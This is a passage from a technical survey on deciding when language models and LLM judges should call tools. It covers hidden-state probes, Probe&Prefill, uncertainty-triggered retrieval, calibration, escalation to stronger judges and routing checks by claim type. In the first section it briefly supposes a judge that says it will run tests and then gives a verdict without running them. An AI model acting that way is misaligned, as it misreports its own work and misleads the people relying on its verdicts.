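An alternative is to have the model reason about whether it needs a tool before it decides. This helped some Qwen models. With reasoning added to the default prompt, Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy.

Reasoning broke tool use in both Llama models. They wrote that they were going to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. Under the default prompt with reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B made two calls in 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama-3.3-70B made no calls, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

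This failure is weak evidence of whether the Llama models could recognise when they needed a tool, because a model that announces a call has apparently decided that it needs one. The models failed to produce the call in the required format. A judge with the same fault could write that it will run the tests and then give a verdict without running them.

### Reading the signal inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues tested whether these numbers reveal that a tool is needed, using a simple classifier called a linear probe:

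1. The model attempts 900 training tasks without tools. A task gets the label 0 (no tool needed) if the answer is right and 1 (tool needed) if it is wrong.
2. The model processes each task's prompt. Before it writes anything, the researchers copy the hidden state at the prompt's last token from every layer. For Qwen3-4B, this gives a list $x$ of 94,720 numbers.
3. Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict the labels through $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1.
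4. The researchers calculate $p$ for the 2,250 test tasks and compare it with whether the model really fails them without tools.

The probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher $p$ than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The probes correctly classified 85–89% of tasks as "needed" or "not needed"; an AUROC of 0.96 doesn't mean 96% accuracy. For Qwen3-14B, which fails about half the tasks without tools, 89% is a large improvement on guessing. Qwen3-1.7B fails about 77% of tasks without tools, so always predicting "needed" would be right about 77% of the time, and its probe's 85% is a smaller improvement.

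### Turning the signal into action

Probe&Prefill uses this signal to write the first sentence of the model's response. If $p$ is below a threshold, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and usually follows the sentence, because it generates each word to fit the text so far. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task.

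With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. They lost 3.6 correct answers for every 100 calls saved, compared with 18.4 with the sparing prompt. The table gives each model's results on the 2,250 tasks.

| | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill | Calls, default | Calls, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
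| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

The average loss is small partly because Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points. Without this model, the average loss is 3.1 points, and Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points. The probe's predictions probably don't explain Llama-3.3-70B's gain, because moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have switched many tasks from one opening sentence to the other, yet the model's calls and accuracy hardly changed. It seems to have benefited from having either opening sentence.

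The method works well on the three smaller Qwen models, which the sparing prompt harmed most. Qwen3-32B needed a lower threshold. At 0.3, it matched its accuracy with the sparing prompt (about 93%) while making 1,493 calls instead of 1,912.

The signal is weaker on ordinary factual questions. When Sun and colleagues applied Qwen3-4B's probe to six public question-answering sets without retraining, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80. Retraining the probe on each set raised the AUROC on four of the six. The retrained probes cut searches by about half on four sets with no loss of accuracy, but Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold for each set after seeing the test results, so these savings are probably overstated.

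### Does a readable signal mean that the model knows?

These results and those of Zeng and colleagues, who blame overuse on models misjudging their own knowledge, can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Zeng and colleagues inferred the misjudgement from the models' behavior, while Sun and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the right answers could do better than the model did. A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model does.

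To locate the failure more directly, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In most cases where the model skipped a tool it needed or called one it didn't, the first probe had correctly predicted whether it needed one, sometimes with near certainty. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

This is weaker evidence of a failure to act than it looks. The researchers trained the first probe to predict correctly whether a tool is needed, so any model error that the probe avoids counts as a failure to act, even if the model could not have used the same information.

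Cheng and colleagues asked four models whether they needed a tool, and the answers were poor. On arithmetic, the correlation between a model's yes or no and its real need was 0.07 to 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Llama-3.1-8B said no to all 817 questions in a factual test and then never searched, although it couldn't answer more than a quarter of them reliably. It acted consistently on a wrong assessment, which fits Zeng and colleagues' explanation. Asking the question also changed whether models called a tool on 18–49% of problems, so an operator can't use it as a neutral measurement.

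Stated self-assessment sometimes works better. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could manage without tools and used its answer to choose the opening sentence, which gave 87.1% accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task. The probe gave 90.4% with the same number of calls.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, give a more direct reason not to assume that a model uses every signal that can be read from it. Their probe could predict tool errors from a small set of neurons, but it did almost as well with random sets of the same size. Changing the neurons that mattered most to the probe affected the model's behavior no more than changing comparison neurons did. They found other directions in the network that did control tool calls. By intervening only when a detector predicted an error, they cut unnecessary calls from 13.1% to 2.6% of prompts with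 no suitable tool.

Cheng and colleagues also used their need probe to force or block calls. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the share of problems where the model's action didn't match its need fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. But that model needed the calculator on only about 14.5% of the problems, so taking the calculator away would have achieved most of the improvement. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing because that model needed the calculator on about 41% of problems, and the probe lowered its mismatches from 37.8% to 14.8%.

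A model deciding whether to call a tool must judge both whether it needs help and whether the tool would help. Wu and colleagues found that hidden states predicted need better than most models' own reports did, but didn't reliably predict whether a tool would help. When Mistral Small 3.1 acted on predicted need, it searched for 73% of entities instead of none, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. On hard arithmetic, the same method raised its calculator use from 5% to 43% of problems, but its accuracy fell from 51% to 43%.

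### Need or difficulty?

Most of When2Tool's hard tasks need a tool and most of its easy ones don't, so a probe could score well just by detecting difficulty. Such a probe would still be useful on similar tasks, but it would fail on tasks that look easier than they are, such as counting the Os in a long letter.

Sun and colleagues compared their probe for tool need with one trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the need probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 tool calls per task, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469. The gap is small, and the need probe was trained on 900 examples, compared with 600 for the difficulty probe. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the need probe relies on surface cues to difficulty.

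The results within each difficulty level are stronger evidence. A probe that could only tell the three levels apart would score 0.5 on tasks of the same level, but the paper's probe scored between 0.83 and 0.96. So it detects something more specific than the level, though that could be the type of task. The easy tasks include naming a capital city and computing a cryptographic hash, and a probe could learn that hash tasks usually need a tool without learning anything about the particular model.

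The tool list could reveal the type of task, since each environment has its own tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shows that the hidden state at the end of the prompt changes with the list of available tools even when the request stays the same. Sun and colleagues trained probes on only three of the five environments in each category, and these performed about as well as the originals. But they tested these probes on all five, so most of the test tasks came from environments the probes had seen in training.

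Cheng and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because every question in a set came with the same tool. Their need signal was clear on arithmetic, where longer expressions look harder, and less consistent on factual questions, where the wording reveals little about how obscure the answer is. On Llama-3.1-70B, the probe reached a moderate score at 86% of the positions tested for arithmetic and 40% for factual questions. This suggests that visible difficulty accounts for much, but not all, of the signal.

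Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested how far such probes depend on wording. Their probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. The probes got all three right on 92–95% of ordinary requests, but on only 58–62% of requests with misleading wording, such as a question that quotes a report called "Current Stock" but also supplies the figure it asks for. Classifiers given only the text scored 36–39% on the misleading requests, so hidden states carry more than surface wording.

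None of these experiments settles whether a probe detects a particular model's limits. Researchers could test this with questions that one model can answer and another can't, checking whether each model's hidden states predict its own failures better than the other model's failures.

### Newer models, closed models and judges

Other groups have found similar but usually weaker signals. When Ke and colleagues rebuilt Sun and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-4B and ran it on When2Tool, they got an AUROC of 0.880, compared with the original 0.948. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) predicted tool need correctly 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. It used different data and a type of probe that was less accurate than the ordinary kind in the paper's own tests.

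For models that reason at length before acting, internal signals may need to be read at a different point. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool before it began writing its reasoning. When they altered the internal signal and the decision flipped, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. However, it is harder to predict that a call will be a mistake than to predict the call itself. In Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, Ke and colleagues could barely detect unnecessary calls at the end of the prompt but detected them much better at the end of the reasoning. Missed calls were already largely predictable at the end of the prompt.

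All these probes require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. For GPT-5.5, Wu and colleagues could only compare what the model said and did with how well it performed. The model sometimes overestimated its need for tools and sometimes underestimated it, so even a recent frontier model can judge this need badly. It is unknown whether its hidden states represent the need more accurately.

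No one appears to have tested for a signal in a judge that it needs a tool. The closest evidence, from *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), concerns verdicts. Across 64 open-weight judges, a small probe could sometimes recover people's preference when the judge's verdict was wrong. The probe's advantage over the verdict was greatest where superficial features strongly predicted people's choices, and it largely disappeared on tasks with explicit grading criteria. It is unknown whether the judges used the information the probe recovered.

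A judge's written verdict may be a poor signal of whether it needs a tool. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that rarely chose verdicts such as "conflicting", even though their instructions allowed them. These judges wrote their reasoning first and committed to a verdict there, so the probabilities of the verdict words couldn't show whether they had considered another option. A probe meant to start a check would have to read the judge's hidden state before it commits to a verdict.

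Building one would mean recording a judge's verdicts without tools and labelling each as right or wrong. A judge can be right by luck, so each case would need several trials, with the order of the answers swapped.

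## Using uncertainty to trigger a check

A judge can reach a provisional verdict from the text alone, measure its confidence, and run a check only when that confidence falls below a threshold. An operator can then adjust the rule for when to check instead of leaving the decision to the judge. Most of the evidence on this policy comes from adaptive retrieval, where a model answering questions searches a document collection only when a trigger condition is met, so the evidence is more about models that answer questions than about judges.

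### Four signals of uncertainty

The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, measure uncertainty as the length-normalised negative log-likelihood of an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$u = -\frac{1}{T}\log P(a \mid q) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Without the division by $T$, long answers would look doubtful simply because they are long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35, but their $u$ is 0.105, the same as for a single token at 0.9. A related measure, entropy, measures how evenly the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens.

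Another signal is disagreement among samples. The system asks the model the same question several times and treats differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. This works on closed models that don't expose their token probabilities, but every sample requires another model call, and a model that makes the same mistake each time will look certain.

The system can also ask the model how confident it is or whether it needs help. The model's judgment can be very poor. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B decide whether to search, it did so on 0.1% of questions, although it could answer only about 23% of them unaided.

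Finally, training can teach a model to write a special marker when it is unsure. The surrounding program then only has to look for the marker.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a judge must rule on 1,000 cases. It is right 98% of the time on 700 easy cases and 60% of the time on 300 hard ones. A check is right 95% of the time, so it is worth making only on the hard cases. The judge isn't told which cases are hard, but its confidence gives some indication.

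| Confidence | Hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 110 | 90 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 60 | 250 |
| 0.95 or more | 40 | 350 |

If the judge adopts the result of every check it makes, different thresholds give these expected results:

| Check when confidence is below | Checks made | Skipped checks | Needless calls | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (never check) | 0 | 300 | 0 | 866 |
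| 0.60 | 100 | 210 | 10 | 897 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 933 |
| 0.95 | 610 | 40 | 350 | 947 |
| (always check) | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 950 |

As the threshold rises, preventing each additional skipped check requires more needless calls. The best threshold depends on how much a check and a wrong verdict cost. If a wrong verdict costs $2 and a check costs 20 cents, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 adds $62 in checks and saves about $27 in errors, so 0.80 is better. If a check costs 5 cents, the same change adds only $15.50 in checks, so 0.95 is better.

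The judge is at least 95% confident on 40 hard cases, and a confidence threshold would reach them all only if every case were checked. A better uncertainty signal would help more than a better threshold, because it would move those cases into lower confidence bands.

### From FLARE to a comparison of 35 methods

Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues introduced an early version of this policy, FLARE, in 2023. When a token's probability falls below a threshold, FLARE searches and rewrites the passage using the results. Self-RAG, by Akari Asai and colleagues, trains the model to write markers that trigger a search and assess the results. Adaptive-RAG, by Soyeong Jeong and colleagues, uses a small classifier to predict whether a question needs no search, one search or several. It therefore decides based on how complex the question appears, not on the model's confidence.

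*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such systems with 27 plain uncertainty estimates. Every method ran on Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows three of the datasets, with accuracy first and the average number of searches per question in brackets. The 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require several linked facts. DRAGIN refines FLARE by ignoring common words and writing better search queries.

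| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) | 37.4% (1) |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6% (0.73) | 65.0% (0.22) | 37.6% (0.95) |
| FLARE | 45.0% (2.07) | 64.8% (1.39) | 42.4% (2.85) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6% (0.98) | 62.8% (0.54) | 45.4% (2.64) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 45.6% (2.92) |

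Maximum entropy, which uses the answer's most uncertain token as its signal, matched or nearly matched the complex systems on the first two sets with far fewer searches. It needed at most two model calls per question, while one complex system needed more than 50. With 500 questions, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the simple uncertainty estimates as comparable on questions that need several facts, but this overstates the results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the estimates trailed the best systems by about seven points. The estimates were also barely selective on all three multi-fact sets, triggering a search for at least 90% of questions. The reported savings for sampling-based estimates are too large, because the call counts seem to leave out the extra samples.

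A high final score is weak evidence that a system's trigger finds the right cases. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, but its signal had an AUROC of only 0.52 (0.5 is guessing) for predicting which questions the model could answer unaided. Its extra searches and better queries must have made up for the weak signal.

### When the trigger pays for itself

A trigger that beats constant searching may still be useless, because an operator could save as much by searching for a random half of the questions. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) therefore compared a trigger with the best policy that used a fixed number of passages, or a random mixture of two numbers, within the same average budget. The trigger used the token probability of the model's unaided answer to decide whether the model would read zero, one or five passages. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on about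 2,000 questions in each of seven settings.

With a budget of half a passage per question, the trigger won in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With one passage or more, it kept a substantial advantage only in some of the settings where the model searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. In the other settings, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, and reading two or three passages every time did as well or better.

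Dong and colleagues explain the difference with a short proof. Let $r$ be the share of questions on which searching turns a wrong answer into a right one, and $h$ the share on which it does the reverse. If accuracy is $A_0$ without searching and $A_1$ with it, a perfect trigger would be right whenever either route is right, so its accuracy would be

$$A_0 + r = A_1 + h.$$

With an unlimited budget, a trigger can beat the larger of $A_0$ and $A_1$ by at most $\min(r, h)$. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, five passages rescued 14.7% of answers ($r$) and spoiled 13.2% ($h$), so a perfect trigger could add about 13 points. The actual trigger added 5.1 points at a budget of two passages. In the small pools, five passages spoiled no more than 3.7% of answers, so there was little to gain from skipping a search. An operator can measure $r$ and $h$ on a labelled sample before building a trigger.

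The trigger also takes time, because the model must answer once before the system can measure its confidence. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this took an estimated 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for fetching a Wikipedia passage and answering with it. The trigger would therefore save time only if it skipped more than 107/132, or 81%, of the searches. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equal time, the trigger did better in only three of the seven settings, and one of those gains mostly disappeared under stricter scoring of the answers. A judge would face the same tradeoff, since running a few lines of code to count letters may well be quicker than producing a provisional verdict to decide whether to run them.

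### Stated confidence in recent closed models

Token probabilities are often unavailable for closed models, so in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) used stated confidence instead. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and searched when the confidence fell below a threshold chosen on separate questions. The best threshold was 0.9 for Claude. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini it was 1.0, so any stated confidence short of complete certainty triggered a search.

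Across 3,000 questions per model, the trigger scored an average F1 of 0.483, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. Always searching scored 0.467 and never searching scored 0.401. The trigger fetched 20.4% fewer passages than always searching but used 28.2% more tokens, because it made an extra call for the provisional answer.

The gain over constant searching may not come from the trigger. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5 was never certain enough to skip a search, so both policies searched for every question. The trigger policy still scored 0.015 higher, nearly the average gain of 0.016. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Sah and colleagues found significant differences from constant searching in only three of 18 combinations of model and question set, and one of those favored constant searching.

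The confidence figures were badly calibrated. A common measure of this is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, and these three models scored between 0.43 and 0.53. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 85%, while 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the true gap is probably smaller.

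### Training models to express doubt

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models to give more honest signals. In one experiment the model stated a confidence $p$ after answering, and earned a reward of $2p - p^2$ if the answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is $r$, its expected reward is

$$r(2p - p^2) + (1-r)(-p^2) = 2rp - p^2,$$

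which is highest when $p = r$. Overstating and understating confidence both lower the reward.

Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. These results are for factual questions, not verdicts.

In a second experiment, the model learned to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning, early enough for a search to change the answer. Without the marker, a right answer scored 5 points and a wrong answer lost 2. With it, a right answer scored 3.5 and a wrong answer scored 0. If r is the chance of being right, the marker raises the expected score when $3.5r > 5r - 2(1-r)$, or when r is below 4/7 (about 57%). The rewards build this threshold into the model, so an operator who wants a more cautious trigger would have to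 retrain it. If the model stated its confidence instead, the operator could adjust the threshold without retraining.

Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training, so about two in five wrong answers still had no marker. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because the model formatted its answers better. The scoring program read a final answer line, which the model wrote in only 58.9% of responses before training and in nearly all of them afterwards. Among responses with that line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

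### Confidence over many steps

A tool-using judge may make a dozen decisions before its verdict, and accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to determine how likely the whole run is to be correct. Suppose a judge takes ten steps, each right 90% of the time, and correctly reports 90% confidence at each one. With these same reports, all ten steps would be right in about 35% of runs if errors occur independently, but in 90% of runs if the errors all fall in the same runs.

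*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves this point in general and reports tests of four models on agent tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. A judge inspecting a long piece of work could therefore skip checks near the end if its threshold was tuned on short cases. Lin and colleagues also argue that a trigger should estimate whether acting now would change the outcome, rather than the chance of failure.

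### The argument for the policy

The case for checking only when confidence is low has three premises:

1. Confidence tracks accuracy.
2. When confidence is low, a check improves the answer.
3. When confidence is high, the answer needs no check.

Confidence tracks accuracy only loosely. In the comparison of 35 methods, maximum entropy predicted which questions Llama-3.1-8B could answer, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.71 depending on the question set. In the three closed models, the correlation between stated confidence and answer quality was about 0.3.

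A judge's confidence can be a good trigger for checks even when it is poorly calibrated, because it only needs to be lower on the cases the judge is more likely to get wrong. For example, a judge might report 99% confidence on cases it gets right 80% of the time and 90% on cases it gets right half the time. It is overconfident on both groups, but a threshold of 95% separates them. Dong and colleagues confirmed this by correcting their models' confidence scores in a way that kept their order. The correction greatly reduced the calibration error and changed none of the trigger's decisions. Calibration does matter when a judge uses its confidence to calculate the value of a check, because overconfidence then makes the check look less useful than it is.

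Whether a check helps at low confidence depends on the tool as well as the judge. Chen and colleagues say that a search is worth making when

$$P_{\text{ret}} \times P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}},$$

where $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance that the search finds the right passage, $P_{\text{gen}}$ the chance that the model then answers correctly, and $P_{\text{param}}$ the chance that it is right from parametric knowledge alone. An obscure question lowers both sides. If the model would be right 30% of the time unaided, and the search finds the passage 30% of the time and the model uses it correctly 80% of the time, searching lowers accuracy to 24%. (The condition assumes that a failed search always produces a wrong answer, which is too pessimistic.)

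Low confidence is a fair guide to whether to start searching but a poor guide to how much to search. Dong and colleagues looked at questions where reading a first passage changed whether the answer was right. Confidence separated the improvements from the harms with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, about the same as guessing.

The third premise fails when a model is confidently wrong. Before training, the model that Guo and colleagues studied gave most of its wrong answers with high confidence, so a trigger based on uncertainty would not have checked them. Such a trigger also misses confident answers that are wrong because a fact has changed since the model's training. Confident answers still need checking less often than uncertain ones. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the threshold for Qwen2.5-72B so that it searched for 70.5%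 of questions instead of 83.5%, its average accuracy stayed at about 40%.

One partial fix is to also check a random share of the confident verdicts. A judge that checked 5% of them would still miss most of the confident errors, but the operator would learn how common those errors are and could adjust the threshold. Another is to always check certain kinds of claims, regardless of confidence.

### Judges that search again when evidence is thin

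Some judges decide whether to keep searching based on the evidence they have found, not their confidence in a verdict. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a judge that assesses factual answers without a reference solution. It writes a search query, summarises the results, reflects on what is still missing and searches again. The published version, *SAGE* (Badshah et al., 2026), reports "substantial to perfect agreement with human evaluations" on several sets of open questions. The judge always has some outside evidence, which protects it against a confident first impression. But it decides for itself what is missing, so it may still stop too early.

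*UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks claims in Urdu, a language with relatively few web pages. The system searches in Urdu first, and if it finds fewer than a set number of text snippets, it translates the query and searches in English too. The table compares this trigger, set at five snippets, with two fixed policies. Each figure is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

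| | Urdu only | English if under five snippets | Always English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FacTool-QA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, BingCheck | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FacTool-QA | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BingCheck | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The trigger clearly improved on the Urdu-only search in one of the four rows. Searching in English every time scored highest in all four. It cost about 45% more than the trigger with GPT-4o ($11.10 against $7.64), but only 14% more with the smaller model. The number of snippets is probably a bad signal because five irrelevant snippets count as much as five good ones. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that loosely related snippets explain why a higher threshold sometimes lowered accuracy.

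### Passing uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses low confidence to trigger a call to a stronger judge rather than a tool. A cheap model compares two answers first. If its confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise a stronger model compares them, with its own threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

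They choose each threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a required rate:

1. The operator collects a few hundred cases with human preferences and sets a tolerated disagreement rate $\alpha$.
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, a program counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with the human majority.
3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, to allow for luck in a small sample.
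4. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the bound exceeds $\alpha$.

For example, if 20 of 200 accepted verdicts disagree with people, the observed disagreement rate is 10%, but the 90% upper bound is about 13%. The threshold passes if the operator tolerates 15% disagreement, but not if the operator tolerates only 10%.

The resulting threshold $\hat{\lambda}$ carries this guarantee:

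$$P(\text{verdict matches the human majority} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \hat{\lambda}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a misleading set of labelled cases. Jung and colleagues extend it to the whole chain of judges. With a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$, their system met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge, supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of splits.

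The guarantee applies to the average over accepted verdicts, so at a target of 85%, up to 15 in 100 may still be wrong, and any of those errors may be a confident one. It covers agreement with people, who can be mistaken about facts. It doesn't cover the cases the system declines, which were more than a third of the total in this test. It also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one exception by labelling answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. A change of subject or language could be a harder test.

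To measure confidence, the full system uses Simulated Annotators, a method that shows each judge example preferences in five different prompts and averages its answers. This made the system 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4-turbo once. With one prompt instead of five, it cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of cases.

This design could trigger checks if a search or a test run replaced the stronger judge. The operator would then have to run the tool on the labelled cases too, because the guarantee would need to cover verdicts given after a check. But a tool may not help with many uncertain verdicts, because low confidence partly reflected differences in taste, which a search can't settle. On the cases the system declined, an average of 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the cases it judged.

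### How well calibrated judges are

Jung and colleagues also measured three judges' confidence on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. Each table cell gives the expected calibration error, then the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence | Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.4% | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.095 / 0.723 |
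| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.4% | 0.293 / 0.581 | 0.306 / 0.505 | 0.058 / 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 0.374 / 0.457 | 0.414 / 0.490 | 0.075 / 0.632 |

Stated confidence was nearly useless for triggering checks on these judges because it ranked their verdicts little better than chance. Token probability was useful only for the strongest judge. Simulated Annotators improved both measures and reduced calibration error most for the two weaker judges. But even with GPT-4-turbo's score of 0.723, many wrong verdicts would still be above any practical threshold.

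These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in newer open judges, including GPT-OSS 20B and judges trained to reason before deciding. It still describes overconfidence as a known fault of language-model judges. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), the ConfidenceBench benchmark now scores frontier models' stated probabilities.

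That work also examines whether a correction fitted to a judge's confidence on one task still works on another. It treats failure to transfer as a risk even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. Uncertainty triggers for solvers have a similar weakness. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted triggers on one set of questions and used them on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the triggers became worse at identifying which questions the model could answer without searching and tended to start searches more often. An operator who tunes a judge's threshold on chat answers would therefore need new labelled cases before using it on code.

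## Choosing the check by the kind of claim

A judge that checks only when it is uncertain misses the errors it makes with confidence. Routing can catch these errors because it uses the kind of claim to decide whether to check and which tool to use. For example, a router might always send dates to a search engine and sums to a code interpreter.

The rule can be a few lines in a prompt. The fact-checking agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has instructions to start with a web search, add a search of scholarly papers for claims about research, and prefer running code for claims about computation. But the form of a claim doesn't always show what kind it is. The router in *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (2026) separates answers that require a derivation from facts to look up, and a number can be either. The year a bridge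 opened, for example, has to be looked up because it can't be calculated.

### A judge with three tools and a fallback

Findeis and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and Apple, built a router into a judge that compares two answers. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each answer and fills in a short form for each tool. For the fact tool, it says whether the text contains facts that a web search could check, whether it could come from a wiki page, whether it solves a maths problem, and whether it gives a word count. It also rates from 0 to 5 how likely a search is to help. For the code tool, it says whether running code might help, and for the maths tool, whether the text involves arithmetic or other maths that needs careful checking.
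2. Each selected tool runs on the answer. The fact tool, which builds on an earlier procedure called SAFE, returns a list of single claims, each marked as true or false. The code and maths tools may run several tests, but pass on only their final conclusion.
3. A model reads the prompt, both answers and all the tool results, then picks the better answer and gives a short reason.
4. If no tool fits either answer, an ordinary judge without tools decides.

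When a tool fits only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools. It therefore skips about half of the checks in such cases, whether or not they are worth making.

### Where the tools helped

Findeis and colleagues added this system to several ordinary judges, two of which ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One of these, the simplest judge, was prompted only to pick the better text. The other used the ArenaHard prompt, which gives detailed instructions and has the judge write its own answer first.

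On 100 pairs of long factual answers with inserted errors, tools raised the simplest judge's agreement with the correct labels from 63% to 81%, but raised the ArenaHard judge's only from 78% to 80%. Without tools, the ArenaHard judge's better prompt gave it a 15-point lead over the simplest judge, nearly as much as the 18 points that judge gained from tools. The two scores with tools are close because the router sent nearly every pair to the tools and rarely used the ordinary judge.

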